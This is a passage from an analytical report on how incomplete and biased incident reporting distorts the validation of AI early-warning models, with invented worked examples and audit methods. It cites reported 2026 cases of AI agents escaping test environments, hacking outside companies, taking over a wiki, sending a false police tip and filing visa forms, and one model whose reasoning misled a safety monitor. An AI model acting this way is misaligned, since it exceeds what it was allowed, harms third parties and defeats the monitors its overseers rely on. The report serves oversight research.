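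A company can also change its mind about an event. In July, Anthropic described its first three breaches as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as intended. By September, after a longer analysis, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and that they had acted recklessly. Under a protocol that counted only incidents caused by misalignment, the labels for all three breaches would have changed even though the events were the same.

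A company that has noticed and classified an incident still has reasons not to report it. Hoefer observes that a candid report is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety engineer, because it sets out what the company knew and when. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. Legal deadlines that run from the moment a company becomes aware of an incident also never start if the company doesn't look for incidents.

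Reports made under the EU's code of practice go to the authorities and not to the public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A validator at the AI Office and one at a university could therefore test the same early-warning model on different outcomes and get different results.

Outsiders find some incidents that developers have not disclosed. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged not disclosing its agents' takeover of a German wiki, which outside researchers reconstructed from the site's edit history. Outsiders are more likely to find incidents that leave traces on public websites than those inside private networks. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* lists how the public learned of recent incidents: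 independent research, and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. GovAI takes this as a sign of important gaps in the incident-reporting rules that several jurisdictions already had by then.

### Sixteen incidents behind a record of eight

Suppose 16 serious incidents happened in the invented dataset, each in its own developer-quarter, but only eight were recorded. The validator sees the same table as before, with six incidents caught and two missed. The model's true performance depends on how many of the eight unrecorded incidents fell in quarters with an alarm.

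| Invented scenario | Hidden incidents with an alarm | Share reported, with and without an alarm | True sensitivity | True precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every hidden incident fell in a quarter without an alarm | 0 | 100% and 20% | 6/16 = 37.5% | 6/40 = 15% |
| Alarms prompt investigation | 2 | 75% and 25% | 8/16 = 50% | 8/40 = 20% |
| Reporting is unrelated to alarms | 6 | 50% and 50% | 12/16 = 75% | 12/40 = 30% |
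| Flagged developers conceal more | 8 | 43% and 100% | 14/16 = 87.5% | 14/40 = 35% |

If reporting is unrelated to alarms, the recorded sensitivity of 75% is correct even though half the incidents are missing. It is too high if alarms bring inspectors who find incidents that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and too low if flagged developers have more to fear and conceal more. The size of the error follows from a simple relation:

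recorded odds of a catch = true odds of a catch × (share reported with an alarm / share reported without)

If a model raised an alarm before six of eight reported incidents, its measured sensitivity is 75%. But if an alarm makes an incident three times as likely to be reported, the recorded odds of 6 to 2 are three times the true odds. The true odds are then 1 to 1, and the true sensitivity is 50%.

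All four scenarios produce the same table, so no calculation from the table can distinguish them. More data of the same kind would not help. If the model caught 600 of 800 recorded incidents, the 95% interval for sensitivity would be 72% to 78%, but the true value could still be 50%. The narrow interval would then make readers more confident in a wrong estimate.

If nobody knows how many of the hidden incidents the model flagged, the validator can still calculate bounds on its sensitivity. With H hidden incidents, the true sensitivity lies between 6/(8 + H) and (6 + H)/(8 + H), as long as H is no larger than the 34 false alarms. The bounds are 37.5% and 87.5% for eight hidden incidents, and 19% and 94% for 24. These bounds don't account for chance. With eight hidden incidents, the exact 95% intervals extend from 15% (for 6 out of 16) to 98% (for 14 out of 16), so almost any sensitivity is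 possible. The validator also needs a source other than the table for the number of hidden incidents.

Hidden incidents, by contrast, can only make precision look too low, because they can turn a false alarm into a correct one but never the reverse. If every recorded incident is real, the model's precision over those five years was therefore at least the recorded 15%. But the true base rate is 16/400, or 4%, so a visit prompted by an alarm would be between 3.75 and 8.75 times as likely as a random visit to find a quarter with an incident, compared with 7.5 times in the record. The risk in quarters without an alarm was recorded as 2 in 360, or 0.6%, but could be as high as 10 in 360, or 2.8%. An inspector who relied on the absence of an alarm could therefore be taking five times the recorded risk.

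Hidden incidents also affect measures that use the full scores. The invented model looks well calibrated because it predicted 8.0 incidents and 8 were recorded, but 16 occurred, so its probabilities are on average half what they should be. AUROC hardly changes if reporting is unrelated to the scores, rising from 0.90 to about 0.91 once the hidden incidents are labelled correctly. However, the recorded data cannot confirm that reporting is unrelated to the scores.

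Incidents that a model flagged can be more likely to be reported even in a retrospective test, where no developer or inspector saw the alarms. The model might give high scores to companies that are large, have had earlier incidents or are in the news. Journalists and regulators watch the same companies, so their incidents are more likely to become public. The recorded sensitivity is then too high, as it would be if alarms had prompted inspections, because incidents the model missed are less likely to be counted.

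### When the developer supplies the inputs too

An early-warning model may take its inputs from a developer's own tests and its outcomes from the same developer's incident reports. Suppose 10 of the 20 invented developers search their systems thoroughly and the other 10 hardly search at all. Each group has eight serious incidents in five years, but the thorough group reports seven of its incidents and the other group reports one. A model whose only input is the number of misbehaviours a developer discloses from its own tests would raise an alarm for the thorough developers in every quarter, because they disclose more.

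Based on reported incidents, this model catches seven of eight. Developers reported incidents in 3.5% of the quarters with an alarm and 0.5% of those without, so an alarm seems to multiply the risk by seven. The actual risk is 4% in both groups, so the alarms are worthless. A significance test would not reveal the problem. If reports were equally likely to come from either group, seven or more of the eight would come from the alarm group only 3.5% of the time. The test would therefore correctly detect a link between alarms and reports, but the link exists because developers in the alarm group disclose incidents more thoroughly.

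A developer that wants a low risk score can withhold bad test results from the model and then conceal an incident. If the model raises no alarm, the validator counts this as a correct prediction, even though the test data were incomplete and the incident went unrecorded. If a victim later reveals the incident, the validator counts a miss, although the model might have raised an alarm if it had received the withheld results.

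An early-warning model's forecast and the recorded outcome can both be wrong without any dishonesty, because the same tool may produce both. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. Of the three breaches the company had analysed in depth, the monitors would have caught two but missed the one that worried it most, by Mythos 5. That model's reasoning led the monitor to treat its surroundings as simulated. If a developer used such a monitor both to supply warning signs to an early-warning model and to look for incidents afterwards, this breach would count as a case where the early-warning model was right to give no warning.

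Developer-supplied inputs can also look reassuring because the developer has not run the right test. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and that it had never run a test with the same mix of real and simulated signs and no permitted solution. A company may also revise its assessments later. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a safety report in which Anthropic corrected its previous one. Entering the corrected report under the original's date would leak information that was not available at that time into the validation data.

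### When the incidents of 2026 became known

The dates of several incidents from 2026 show how much time can pass between the steps. The table gives only the month if a more exact date is not public or the row covers several events.

| Developer and event | Occurred | Developer learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: six reports of misbehaviour | From October 2025 | May 25 to August 9, 2026 | September 16, 2026 |
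| Anthropic: fourth test breach | January 2026 | August 2026 | September 2026 |
| Anthropic: first three test breaches | From April 2026 | July 24, 2026 | July 30, 2026 |
| Google: breaches of three companies | May 2026 | Late July 2026 | September 18, 2026 |
| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police | July 18, 2026 | September 28, 2026 | October 9, 2026 |
| Anthropic: State Department visa forms | May and August, year disputed | Late September 2026 | October 9, 2026 |

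The dates for Anthropic's breaches come from the company's own statements. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* is the primary source for the publication of its six reports. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the discovery dates for those reports, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* gives the earliest date of occurrence. The two newspaper articles seem to share one event, in which a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file. If so, OpenAI took about seven months to discover the event and almost four more to publish its report.

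The Tribune's *Google's Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that the testing firm Irregular told Google about the incident in late July, and that Google did not disclose it publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google confirmed the incident on the Friday the Journal's report appeared.

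Basic facts about an incident can remain unsettled after disclosure, as the visa forms show. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), which cites a State Department official, dates 19 of the 20 forms to August 2025 and the other to May 2026. HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates all of them to 2026. If the incident is dated by the first form, it would begin in the third quarter of 2025 on PJ Media's account and the second quarter of 2026 on HuffPost's. An alarm for Anthropic in either quarter could be correct on one account and false on the other.

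Late disclosure can substantially change a model's measured precision even when its alarms stay the same. Under the invented protocol's definition of a serious incident, the public record on July 1 contained no breach for Anthropic or Google in the first two quarters of 2026. By July 31, it contained one for Anthropic's second quarter. By September 19, it also contained breaches for Anthropic's first quarter and Google's second. A model that had raised an alarm for all four developer-quarters would have had a measured precision of 0% on July 1, 25% on July 31 and 75% on September 19.

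Waiting longer before scoring reduces this error but doesn't remove it. A validator who waited three months after the end of each quarter would have counted Google's breaches, with 12 days to spare, but missed Anthropic's January breach, which became public more than two months after that cutoff. The table probably understates the usual delay, because it can include only incidents that are already public. An incident from May 2026 that takes eleven months to become public will not appear until April 2027.

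Anthropic accounts for four of the six rows, but that is weak evidence that its models misbehave most. The company searched hundreds of millions of transcripts, and PJ Media quotes it as saying it then broadened the search to less severe cases. Unless other developers have searched as widely, an early-warning model trained on this record could learn to flag the company that searches its own logs most thoroughly.

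### What the companies say in their defence

Anthropic stresses that it found the first three breaches through its own review, before the victims it reached had noticed anything. It disclosed the breaches six days after identifying them and urged other developers to do similar reviews. It has also agreed to give METR wide access to staff and transcripts, including transcripts from outside the period of the breaches. It attributes its mistaken judgement in July to wanting to disclose quickly. A company that waited for a complete analysis would give validators better labels, but later.

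Anthropic said that the October cases had minimal real-world impact and that it had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable", even though their spam filter had stopped it, as Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, and it then took nine days to tell the police.

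Google argued that its case did not warrant public disclosure because the model did no damage and stopped each time it recognised that it had reached a real company. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to find security flaws, and said it had informed the three companies and the federal authorities. The Tribune reports that industry observers disputed this account and saw a serious failure of containment. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) attributes the breaches to a misconfiguration by the testing partner. Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July.

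Google's argument may be a fair view of how much harm was done, but a validator cannot use it to decide whether an event counts as an incident. Whether a model stopped in time bears on severity, and the protocol should assess it the same way for every developer. If Google applies a damage test and Anthropic does not, identical events will count as incidents at Anthropic but not at Google, where an early-warning model will be scored as correct for giving no warning.

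OpenAI's defence is that nobody had set a standard. In a post on X reported by Gizmodo, it wrote that it was "past time" to define when and how it shares such incidents. It also conceded that its earlier reporting had been less systematic and less frequent than ideal, according to the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny. Its new policy favours disclosure even when an event's significance is uncertain. Researchers pass cases to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further, so reporting still depends heavily on the judgement of a few employees.

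None of these sources shows that a company hid an incident it believed it had to report. But until the facts come out, an incident that a developer has overlooked in good faith is mislabeled in the validation data just as a concealed one is. Overlooked incidents are likely to be concentrated where monitoring is weak and warning signs are few, so their absence makes a model look more sensitive than it is. Concealed incidents may instead be concentrated where regulators are already suspicious, which would make the model look less sensitive than it is.

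### Under-reporting in drug safety

Drug safety offers some of the best evidence on how many events a reporting system can miss. Doctors in many countries are supposed to report suspected side effects, and researchers can compare the number of reports with the number of cases they find by searching medical records or following patients closely. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and in the middle half of the studies it ranged from 82% to 98%.

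Most serious adverse drug reactions also went unreported. In general practice studies that compared all reactions with the more serious ones, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the serious ones. In hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was about 95%. In studies of a specific drug and a specific serious side effect, it was 85%.

If 80% of AI incidents went unreported, the eight recorded in the invented dataset would represent 40, and the model's true sensitivity could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. If 94% went unreported, there would have been about 133 incidents. The model raised only 40 alarms, so it could have caught at most 30% of those incidents. Heavy under-reporting can therefore rule out high sensitivity when a model raises few alarms.

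These percentages do not transfer directly to AI. A doctor often cannot tell whether a drug or an illness caused a symptom, whereas a breach of a company's systems is easier to recognise once someone finds it. AI developers also keep transcripts that they can search months later, as Anthropic did. But AI developers report on their own products, while doctors who report side effects are usually reporting on somebody else's. The drug studies show that a reporting system with a clear purpose and trained reporters can run for decades and still miss most of what it is meant to record.

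### When reports rise and incidents do not

Publicity can greatly increase the number of reports. In New Zealand, the authorities had received 14 reports of side effects from the thyroid drug Eltroxin in 30 years. In 2007 the manufacturer changed the tablets' inactive ingredients but not the active one, and newspapers and television began to cover patients' complaints. *Thyroxine* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009) records more than 1,400 reports in 18 months, about 2,000 times the earlier rate. Some patients may well have had trouble with the switch, but such a large increase mostly reflects people noticing symptoms, attributing them to the tablets and knowing where to complain.

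A new legal duty to report can have a similar, if smaller, effect. The UK Information Commissioner's Office received about 3,300 reports of personal data breaches in the year from April 2017. In May 2018 the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, made many such reports compulsory, and the office received about 14,000 over roughly the next year, according to its *GDPR: One Year On* (2019). The number of breaches is unlikely to have risen fourfold, so much of the increase was probably due to the new duty.

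In 2026, publicity about one breach led to the discovery of others. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face breach, and says that the acknowledgement was the reason. Irregular contacted Google after the same news. The breaches they found had happened in earlier months, so a chart by disclosure date would show a late-summer rise in incidents that largely reflects increased searching. If someone had issued alarms for both companies on July 22, predicting incidents within three months, both would look correct by disclosure date, even though the breaches at Google and at least some of those at Anthropic had already happened.

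A surge in reporting can also make a useless model look good in a longer test. Suppose that eight of the 16 invented incidents happened in the first ten quarters and eight in the last ten. Halfway through, a new reporting duty raises the share reported from 25% to 75%, so the record contains two incidents from the first half and six from the second. A rule that raises an alarm for every developer in each of the last ten quarters catches six of the eight recorded incidents, a sensitivity of 75%. Recorded risk triples, from 1% to 3% of developer-quarters, while the true risk stays at 4%. A statistical model could find this pattern by itself from any input that grows over time, such as the number of AI agents in use or of news stories about them.

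The same surge can make a sound model look bad. A model calibrated on the first ten quarters would predict two recorded incidents in the next ten, but the validator would find six. The validator could easily conclude that the model underestimates a growing danger, even though the danger had not grown.

A change in one company's disclosure policy is harder to spot than a change in the law. Under OpenAI's new policy, an event can qualify for disclosure even if it caused no harm and isn't part of a pattern, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI cautions that its six reports do not indicate how often such behaviour occurs. If Google keeps its stricter disclosure standard, the two companies' records will diverge from September 2026 even if their models behave identically. An early-warning model that ranks OpenAI as riskier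 than Google from then on would score well because the companies' policies differ, even if their models pose the same risk.

After a surge in reporting, public attention may move elsewhere and companies may stop rereading old transcripts. Recorded incidents could then fall while real ones increase. A model that had learned to lower its scores as news coverage declined would appear well calibrated throughout this period.

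## Checking and correcting developer-reported outcomes

Finding out how many incidents are missing from the record requires checking the quarters in which developers reported none. In the invented dataset, these are the 34 quarters with an alarm and the 358 "silent" quarters without one. The best method is an audit, in which outsiders search a developer's records for a given quarter. Other methods need less access but require stronger assumptions.

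### Auditing quarters without a report

An auditor with little time might check only the alarm quarters, since there are few of them and the model rates them as the riskiest. Suppose auditors check all 34 and find two hidden incidents. The model has now caught 8 of 10 known incidents, so its sensitivity rises from 75% to 80%. Checking only alarm quarters can never lower sensitivity, because every incident found there is one the model caught. Medical researchers call this verification bias, which arises when doctors mostly biopsy patients with abnormal-looking scans.

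The auditors therefore also need to check a random sample of the quarters with no reported incidents. If they check 60 of the 358 and find one unreported incident, they can estimate that there were about six in total, because each checked quarter represents about six quarters.

| Invented data | Reported incidents | Unreported quarters checked | Hidden incidents found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
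| Alarm | 6 | 34 of 34 | 2 | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| No alarm | 2 | 60 of 358 | 1 | 2 + 1 × 358/60 ≈ 8 |

The estimated sensitivity is 8/16, or 50%. In the example, the correction also raises estimated precision from 15% to 20%, and the estimated risk of an incident in a quarter without an alarm from 0.6% to 2.2%. Begg and Greenes published this kind of correction for medical tests in 1983.

The two reported misses must stay out of the weighting because they were found through reports, not through the random sample. Pooling them with the sample would give three incidents in 62 quarters, which would scale up to about 17 and produce a sensitivity of 31%.

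The estimate of 50% depends heavily on the single incident found in a silent quarter. The exact 95% interval for 1 in 60 runs from 0.04% to 9%, which corresponds to a sensitivity of roughly 20% to 80%. (The top of the range is really 73%, or 8/11, since the auditors know that at least one hidden incident exists.) This range reflects only the luck of the audit sample. If the silent quarters contained exactly six hidden incidents, a sample of 60 would give these results:

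| Hidden incidents found in the sample | Chance | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 80% |
| 1 | 41% | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | 36% |
| 3 or more | 6% | 29% or less |

Medical studies have the same weakness. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of a scan with an apparent sensitivity of 91% among patients who had a biopsy. Correcting for the patients who had no biopsy lowers it to 57%, but that figure depends on five cancers found among 40 biopsied patients with normal scans. With two such cancers it would be 77%, and with one it would be 87%. They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which doctors verified only 10% of the results. Its AUROC estimate was about as precise as that of a fully verified study of 100 people.

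Narrowing the range substantially requires a larger audit. If the auditors checked half of the silent quarters and found three hidden incidents, the estimate would still be 50%, but the range would shrink to between 33% and 62%. They could also check a larger share of the silent quarters with higher scores, where hidden incidents are more likely, as long as they weight each quarter by the inverse of its chance of selection. This can widen the range if they check very few of the lowest-scoring quarters, because one incident found there would count as dozens.

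### What can spoil an audit

The correction assumes that auditors pick quarters at random from those with the same alarm status. This fails if the developer chooses the quarters or if the auditors follow up rumours. Auditors should still investigate a credible tip, but an incident found that way should count as one, like a reported incident, not as six. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues warn in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that nobody can test the assumption of random selection with the data at hand, because the information that would reveal a problem is missing.

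The auditors also have to search every quarter in the same way. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a simple test for elbow fractures. Patients who tested positive were supposed to have an X-ray, while those who tested negative got a telephone call about a week later. However, 181 patients who tested negative had an X-ray anyway. When the results were corrected using these patients, the share of negative results that were right fell below the researchers' target of 97%. An AI regulator would make the same mistake if it sent inspectors to developers with an alarm but only sent the others a questionnaire. If the questionnaire uncovered only one hidden incident in three, the quarters without an alarm in the example would contain about 18 hidden incidents instead of six, and the true sensitivity would be 29%.

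Even a uniform search will miss some incidents. Suppose the auditors find half of the hidden incidents, whether or not there was an alarm. The totals are then 10 with an alarm and about 14 without, for a sensitivity of 42%. Auditors can estimate their own miss rate by having two teams search some of the same quarters separately, or by planting records of fictitious incidents for the team to find.

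Neither the auditors nor the developer's staff should know which quarters had an alarm. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) describes a prostate cancer study with similar blinding. Each man had three screening tests, and the operators of each test did not know the results of the others. Men with a positive result learned only that at least one test was positive. Seventeen of them left before their biopsy. They resembled those who stayed, and Day and colleagues find this plausible because the men did not know their individual results. The study still checked almost nobody who was negative on all three tests, and Day and colleagues recommend verifying a random share of such people.

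### Deciding what counts without seeing the alarms

Somebody has to decide which of the events described in an audit are serious incidents. Suppose the auditors find four borderline events in the invented dataset, two in quarters with an alarm and two in quarters without. Counting all four gives the model a sensitivity of 8/12, or 67%, and counting none leaves it at 75%. An assessor who knows about the alarms might judge an event more serious because the model had warned of it, and so count only the two that followed an alarm. That would give a sensitivity of 8/10, or 80%, which is higher than either consistent rule gives.

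The case files should therefore leave out scores, alarms and anything that reveals them, such as a note that the regulator inspected the company that month. At least two assessors should judge each case separately before discussing it. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) had a second person review all 487 records in their catalogue of AI agent failures. The reviewer could see the existing labels, so Kumar and colleagues rightly did not present the result as a measure of agreement.

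Experienced assessors often disagree about how to classify an incident. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents from the AI Incident Database. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU AI Act. Weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The low agreement on severity is worrying for anyone validating an early-warning model, because severity separates serious incidents from minor ones.

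The pilot also compared eight language models' classifications with the consensus the two reviewers reached after discussion. Several models agreed with the consensus on severity at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. Four of the eight did worse than chance on the EU risk level. Claude Opus 4.6 then suggested clearer instructions, and it matched or beat the human benchmark on all five of the tracker's classifications when using them.

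Two things make matching that benchmark less impressive. A consensus contains fewer mistakes than one person's first judgement, so each reviewer would probably also have agreed more with the consensus than with the other reviewer. The researchers also wrote the clearer instructions after seeing errors on the same ten incidents they used for the final comparison. MIT plans to check the instructions on separate incidents. Until then, a language model could reasonably serve as an extra assessor that flags cases for discussion, provided its maker is not one of the developers it is assessing.

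Some cases will remain uncertain even with better instructions. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty about causes, severity and the extent of harm is unavoidable. To account for this, Kumar and colleagues mark contested labels and recalculate their results with those labels changed in whichever direction matters most. They found that 33% of agent-caused events involved real harm, with a range of 27% to 42% when the contested labels were changed. In the invented dataset, if the assessors disagreed about one of the six catches and one of the two misses, sensitivity could range from 5/7 (71%) to 6/7 (86%).

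### Comparing media reports with mandatory ones

Where no audit is possible, a validator can compare developers' reports with a record that someone else keeps, such as a public database built from news stories. Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where such a database can be checked against a fuller record, because California requires companies testing them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and mileage every year, with penalties for failing to comply.

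Chen and colleagues compared these reports with the incidents involving self-driving cars in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while the companies reported up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Because news stories appear late, they also shifted one series against the other by up to six months. The highest correlation, 0.199 at a two-month shift, was not statistically significant.

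They then used each series to place every month in one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion". The two series gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance (kappa = 0.062). They also searched for sudden changes in level and found three in the media series and five in the collision reports, but only two of these coincided. For instance, the collision reports showed a change in mid-2023 that did not appear in the media series.

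Part of the disagreement over phases was inevitable. The database had no incident in 46 of the 85 months studied, so those months were in the phase "no evidenced occurrence". The collision reports never fell in that phase, so those months could not match. Judging from the percentages, about 13 of the other 39 months matched, against about eight expected by chance. That is still poor agreement, but slightly better than one would infer from the kappa. The paper reports 85 months, but the dates it gives for the comparison span 74.

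Chen and colleagues treat the collision reports as the best available approximation of the truth, but these also come from the companies. They are more trustworthy than voluntary disclosures because the law requires them, and because a collision usually leaves a damaged car and often another driver who can complain. When an AI agent breaks into a server, there may be no witness. A minor scrape belongs in a collision report but rarely makes the news, so the low correlation between the two sources does not show that journalists miss serious crashes. Checking how many of the most severe collisions appear in the database would test that directly.

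Researchers can use the mileage records to calculate an incident rate, which few other AI incident data allow. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of media-reported incidents was roughly flat while the number per million miles fell. Chen and colleagues infer that growth in driving, rather than worsening safety, explains the incident counts. However, this decline in the rate could easily be due to chance (p = 0.274).

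News databases are therefore a poor check on a developer's quarterly total, although a single article can still reveal an incident missing from it. Mengesha and colleagues add that these databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English. Company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission are another possible source, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares them with 1,901 AI incidents. But the comparison leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. It also matches filings to incidents by type of risk, so a match does not confirm that a company disclosed a particular event.

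### Estimating missing incidents from two lists

Two incomplete lists can sometimes reveal how many incidents are on neither. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them and later see what share of a second catch has marks. Suppose the invented developers reported 8 serious incidents and outside investigators independently found 6, of which 3 were also on the developers' list. The developers had therefore reported half of what the investigators found. If they reported half of all incidents, the total is

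8 × 6 / 3 = 16

The two lists together contain 11 different incidents, so about five remain unknown. With numbers this small, chance strongly affects the estimate. If there were 16 incidents, the lists would have two, three or four in common about 88% of the time, giving estimated totals of 24, 16 and 12 respectively.

The more serious problem is that both lists may contain the same conspicuous cases. Suppose 40 incidents really happened, 8 of them conspicuous and 32 obscure:

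| Invented data | Conspicuous | Obscure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Reported by developers | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Found by investigators | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| On both lists | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula again gives 16, but the true number is 40. Conspicuous incidents make the overlap large, which makes it seem that both groups have found most of the incidents.

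Copying between lists also makes the estimated total too low. If investigators add all eight of the developers' disclosures to the three incidents they found alone, the formula gives 8 × 11 / 8 = 11, which is just the number of incidents already known. Public AI incident databases have this problem because journalists write about what companies disclose. If investigators instead concentrate on events that a company has not disclosed, the overlap will be too small and the estimated total too high.

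Researchers can reduce these errors by using more lists and separating different kinds of incident. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) records which of several reporting systems picked up each fatal incident, which group the incident belongs to and how many people died. In the example above, splitting the incidents by conspicuousness gives the right answer for the conspicuous ones, 6 × 4 / 3 = 8. But none of the obscure ones appears on both lists, so the formula would divide by zero.

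To calculate sensitivity, the validator also has to split the estimated total by whether there was an alarm. Suppose developers reported six incidents in quarters with an alarm and two in quarters without one. Investigators found four incidents in the quarters with an alarm, two of them already reported, and two in the quarters without, one of them already reported. The estimates are 6 × 4 / 2 = 12 incidents with an alarm and 2 × 2 / 1 = 4 without, for a sensitivity of 75%. If one of the two unreported incidents found in quarters with an alarm had instead fallen in a quarter without one, sensitivity would be 60%.

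Kumar and colleagues collected 602 candidate records from 17 kinds of source and merged 115 duplicates. They did not use the duplicates to estimate what was missing, because their sources overlapped and were not random samples. The same caution applies to any capture-recapture estimate from today's public AI incident lists.

### Treating unreported quarters as unknown

Computer scientists have a different approach to incomplete records, called learning from positive and unlabelled data. It treats a reported incident as a definite positive and every other quarter as unknown, instead of assuming that no report means no incident. The best-known version comes from Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. They assume that each incident has the same chance of entering the record, whatever its circumstances. A model trained on reports then needs only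 one correction:

probability of an incident = probability of a reported incident / share of incidents reported

If developers report half of all incidents, every probability in the invented model doubles, but the ranking of the quarters does not change.

Elkan and Noto estimate the share of positives that are reported from the data, by averaging the model's scores over the known positives. In an artificial example where the true share was 20%, this gave 19.3%. The estimate relies on the inputs identifying the known positives with near certainty. Their main application, deciding whether a protein belongs in a specialised database, may come close to this, but a developer's future is much less predictable. For the invented early-warning model, the average score of the eight reported incidents is 0.15, which would wrongly imply that developers report 15% of incidents and that about 52 occurred.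 Even if developers reported every incident, the average would still be 0.15 because of ordinary uncertainty about the future.

A validator could instead take the share of incidents that developers report from an audit. In the worked example, auditors estimated that developers had reported 8 of 16 incidents, or 50%. But the audit also suggests that developers reported 75% of incidents in quarters with an alarm and only 25% in quarters without one, so the assumption that every incident has an equal chance of being reported does not hold. Doubling every score would predict 12 incidents in the alarm quarters, where the auditors counted 8.

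Later research relaxes the assumption. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) points out that labelled examples are often the ones easier to obtain or more obviously positive. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) allows the chance of a label to depend on known characteristics. For AI developers, these might include a company's size, its earlier incidents and how thoroughly it searches its logs. If reporting also depends on something unrecorded, such as how embarrassing the incident was, the correction will still be wrong.

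### The access each method needs

| Method | What the validator needs | Main obstacle at present |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Logs, monitoring alerts and staff interviews for quarters the developer did not choose | Developers control access |
| Blinded assessment | Detailed case files without scores or alarms | Public accounts often lack detail |
| Comparison of sources | A second record that covers the same events | Few kinds of AI system have one |
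| Capture-recapture | Independent lists with enough detail to match events | Public lists copy from one another |
| Positive and unlabelled data | An estimate of the share reported, and what it depends on | A reliable estimate needs an audit |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for outside access, defining four levels of assurance. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second gives auditors more non-public information, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the paper considers the top two levels infeasible for now. An audit of silent quarters would probably need at least the second level, and could still miss an incident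 the company had deliberately hidden.

Most of the proposal concerns whether a company's safety claims and practices are sound. A validator needs the auditors to check a random sample of past quarters, which is a narrower task, and would have to include it in their instructions. The developer would also have to keep its logs long enough for the auditors to check those quarters. Anthropic's scan of its old transcripts suggests that searching a large archive is technically possible.

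An embedded evaluator, an outside expert who works inside the company for months at a time, could see events before staff decide whether to report them. Anthropic moved toward this arrangement when it agreed to give METR access after its breaches, but the company had already disclosed those incidents. An evaluator who depends on the company for access and daily cooperation may become reluctant to call a borderline event an incident. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

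Employees may know about incidents that no outsider would find. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks or violations of the law. A whistleblower's report can prove that a developer's record is incomplete, but evaluators can't weight it like an audit result, because employees choose what to report and may report only the worst cases.

Shared incident exchanges remain mostly proposals. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) recommend that insurers pool their policyholders' incidents in one database and that governments require disclosure of severe ones. They also suggest an anonymous reporting system at NIST, the US standards agency, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. Insurance claims could be particularly useful, because a company that wants compensation has a reason to report its loss. An anonymous report would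 be less useful for validation unless a trusted custodian could link it to a developer and a quarter. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA says its voluntary reports cannot be used to estimate how often events happen.

### Developers' objections

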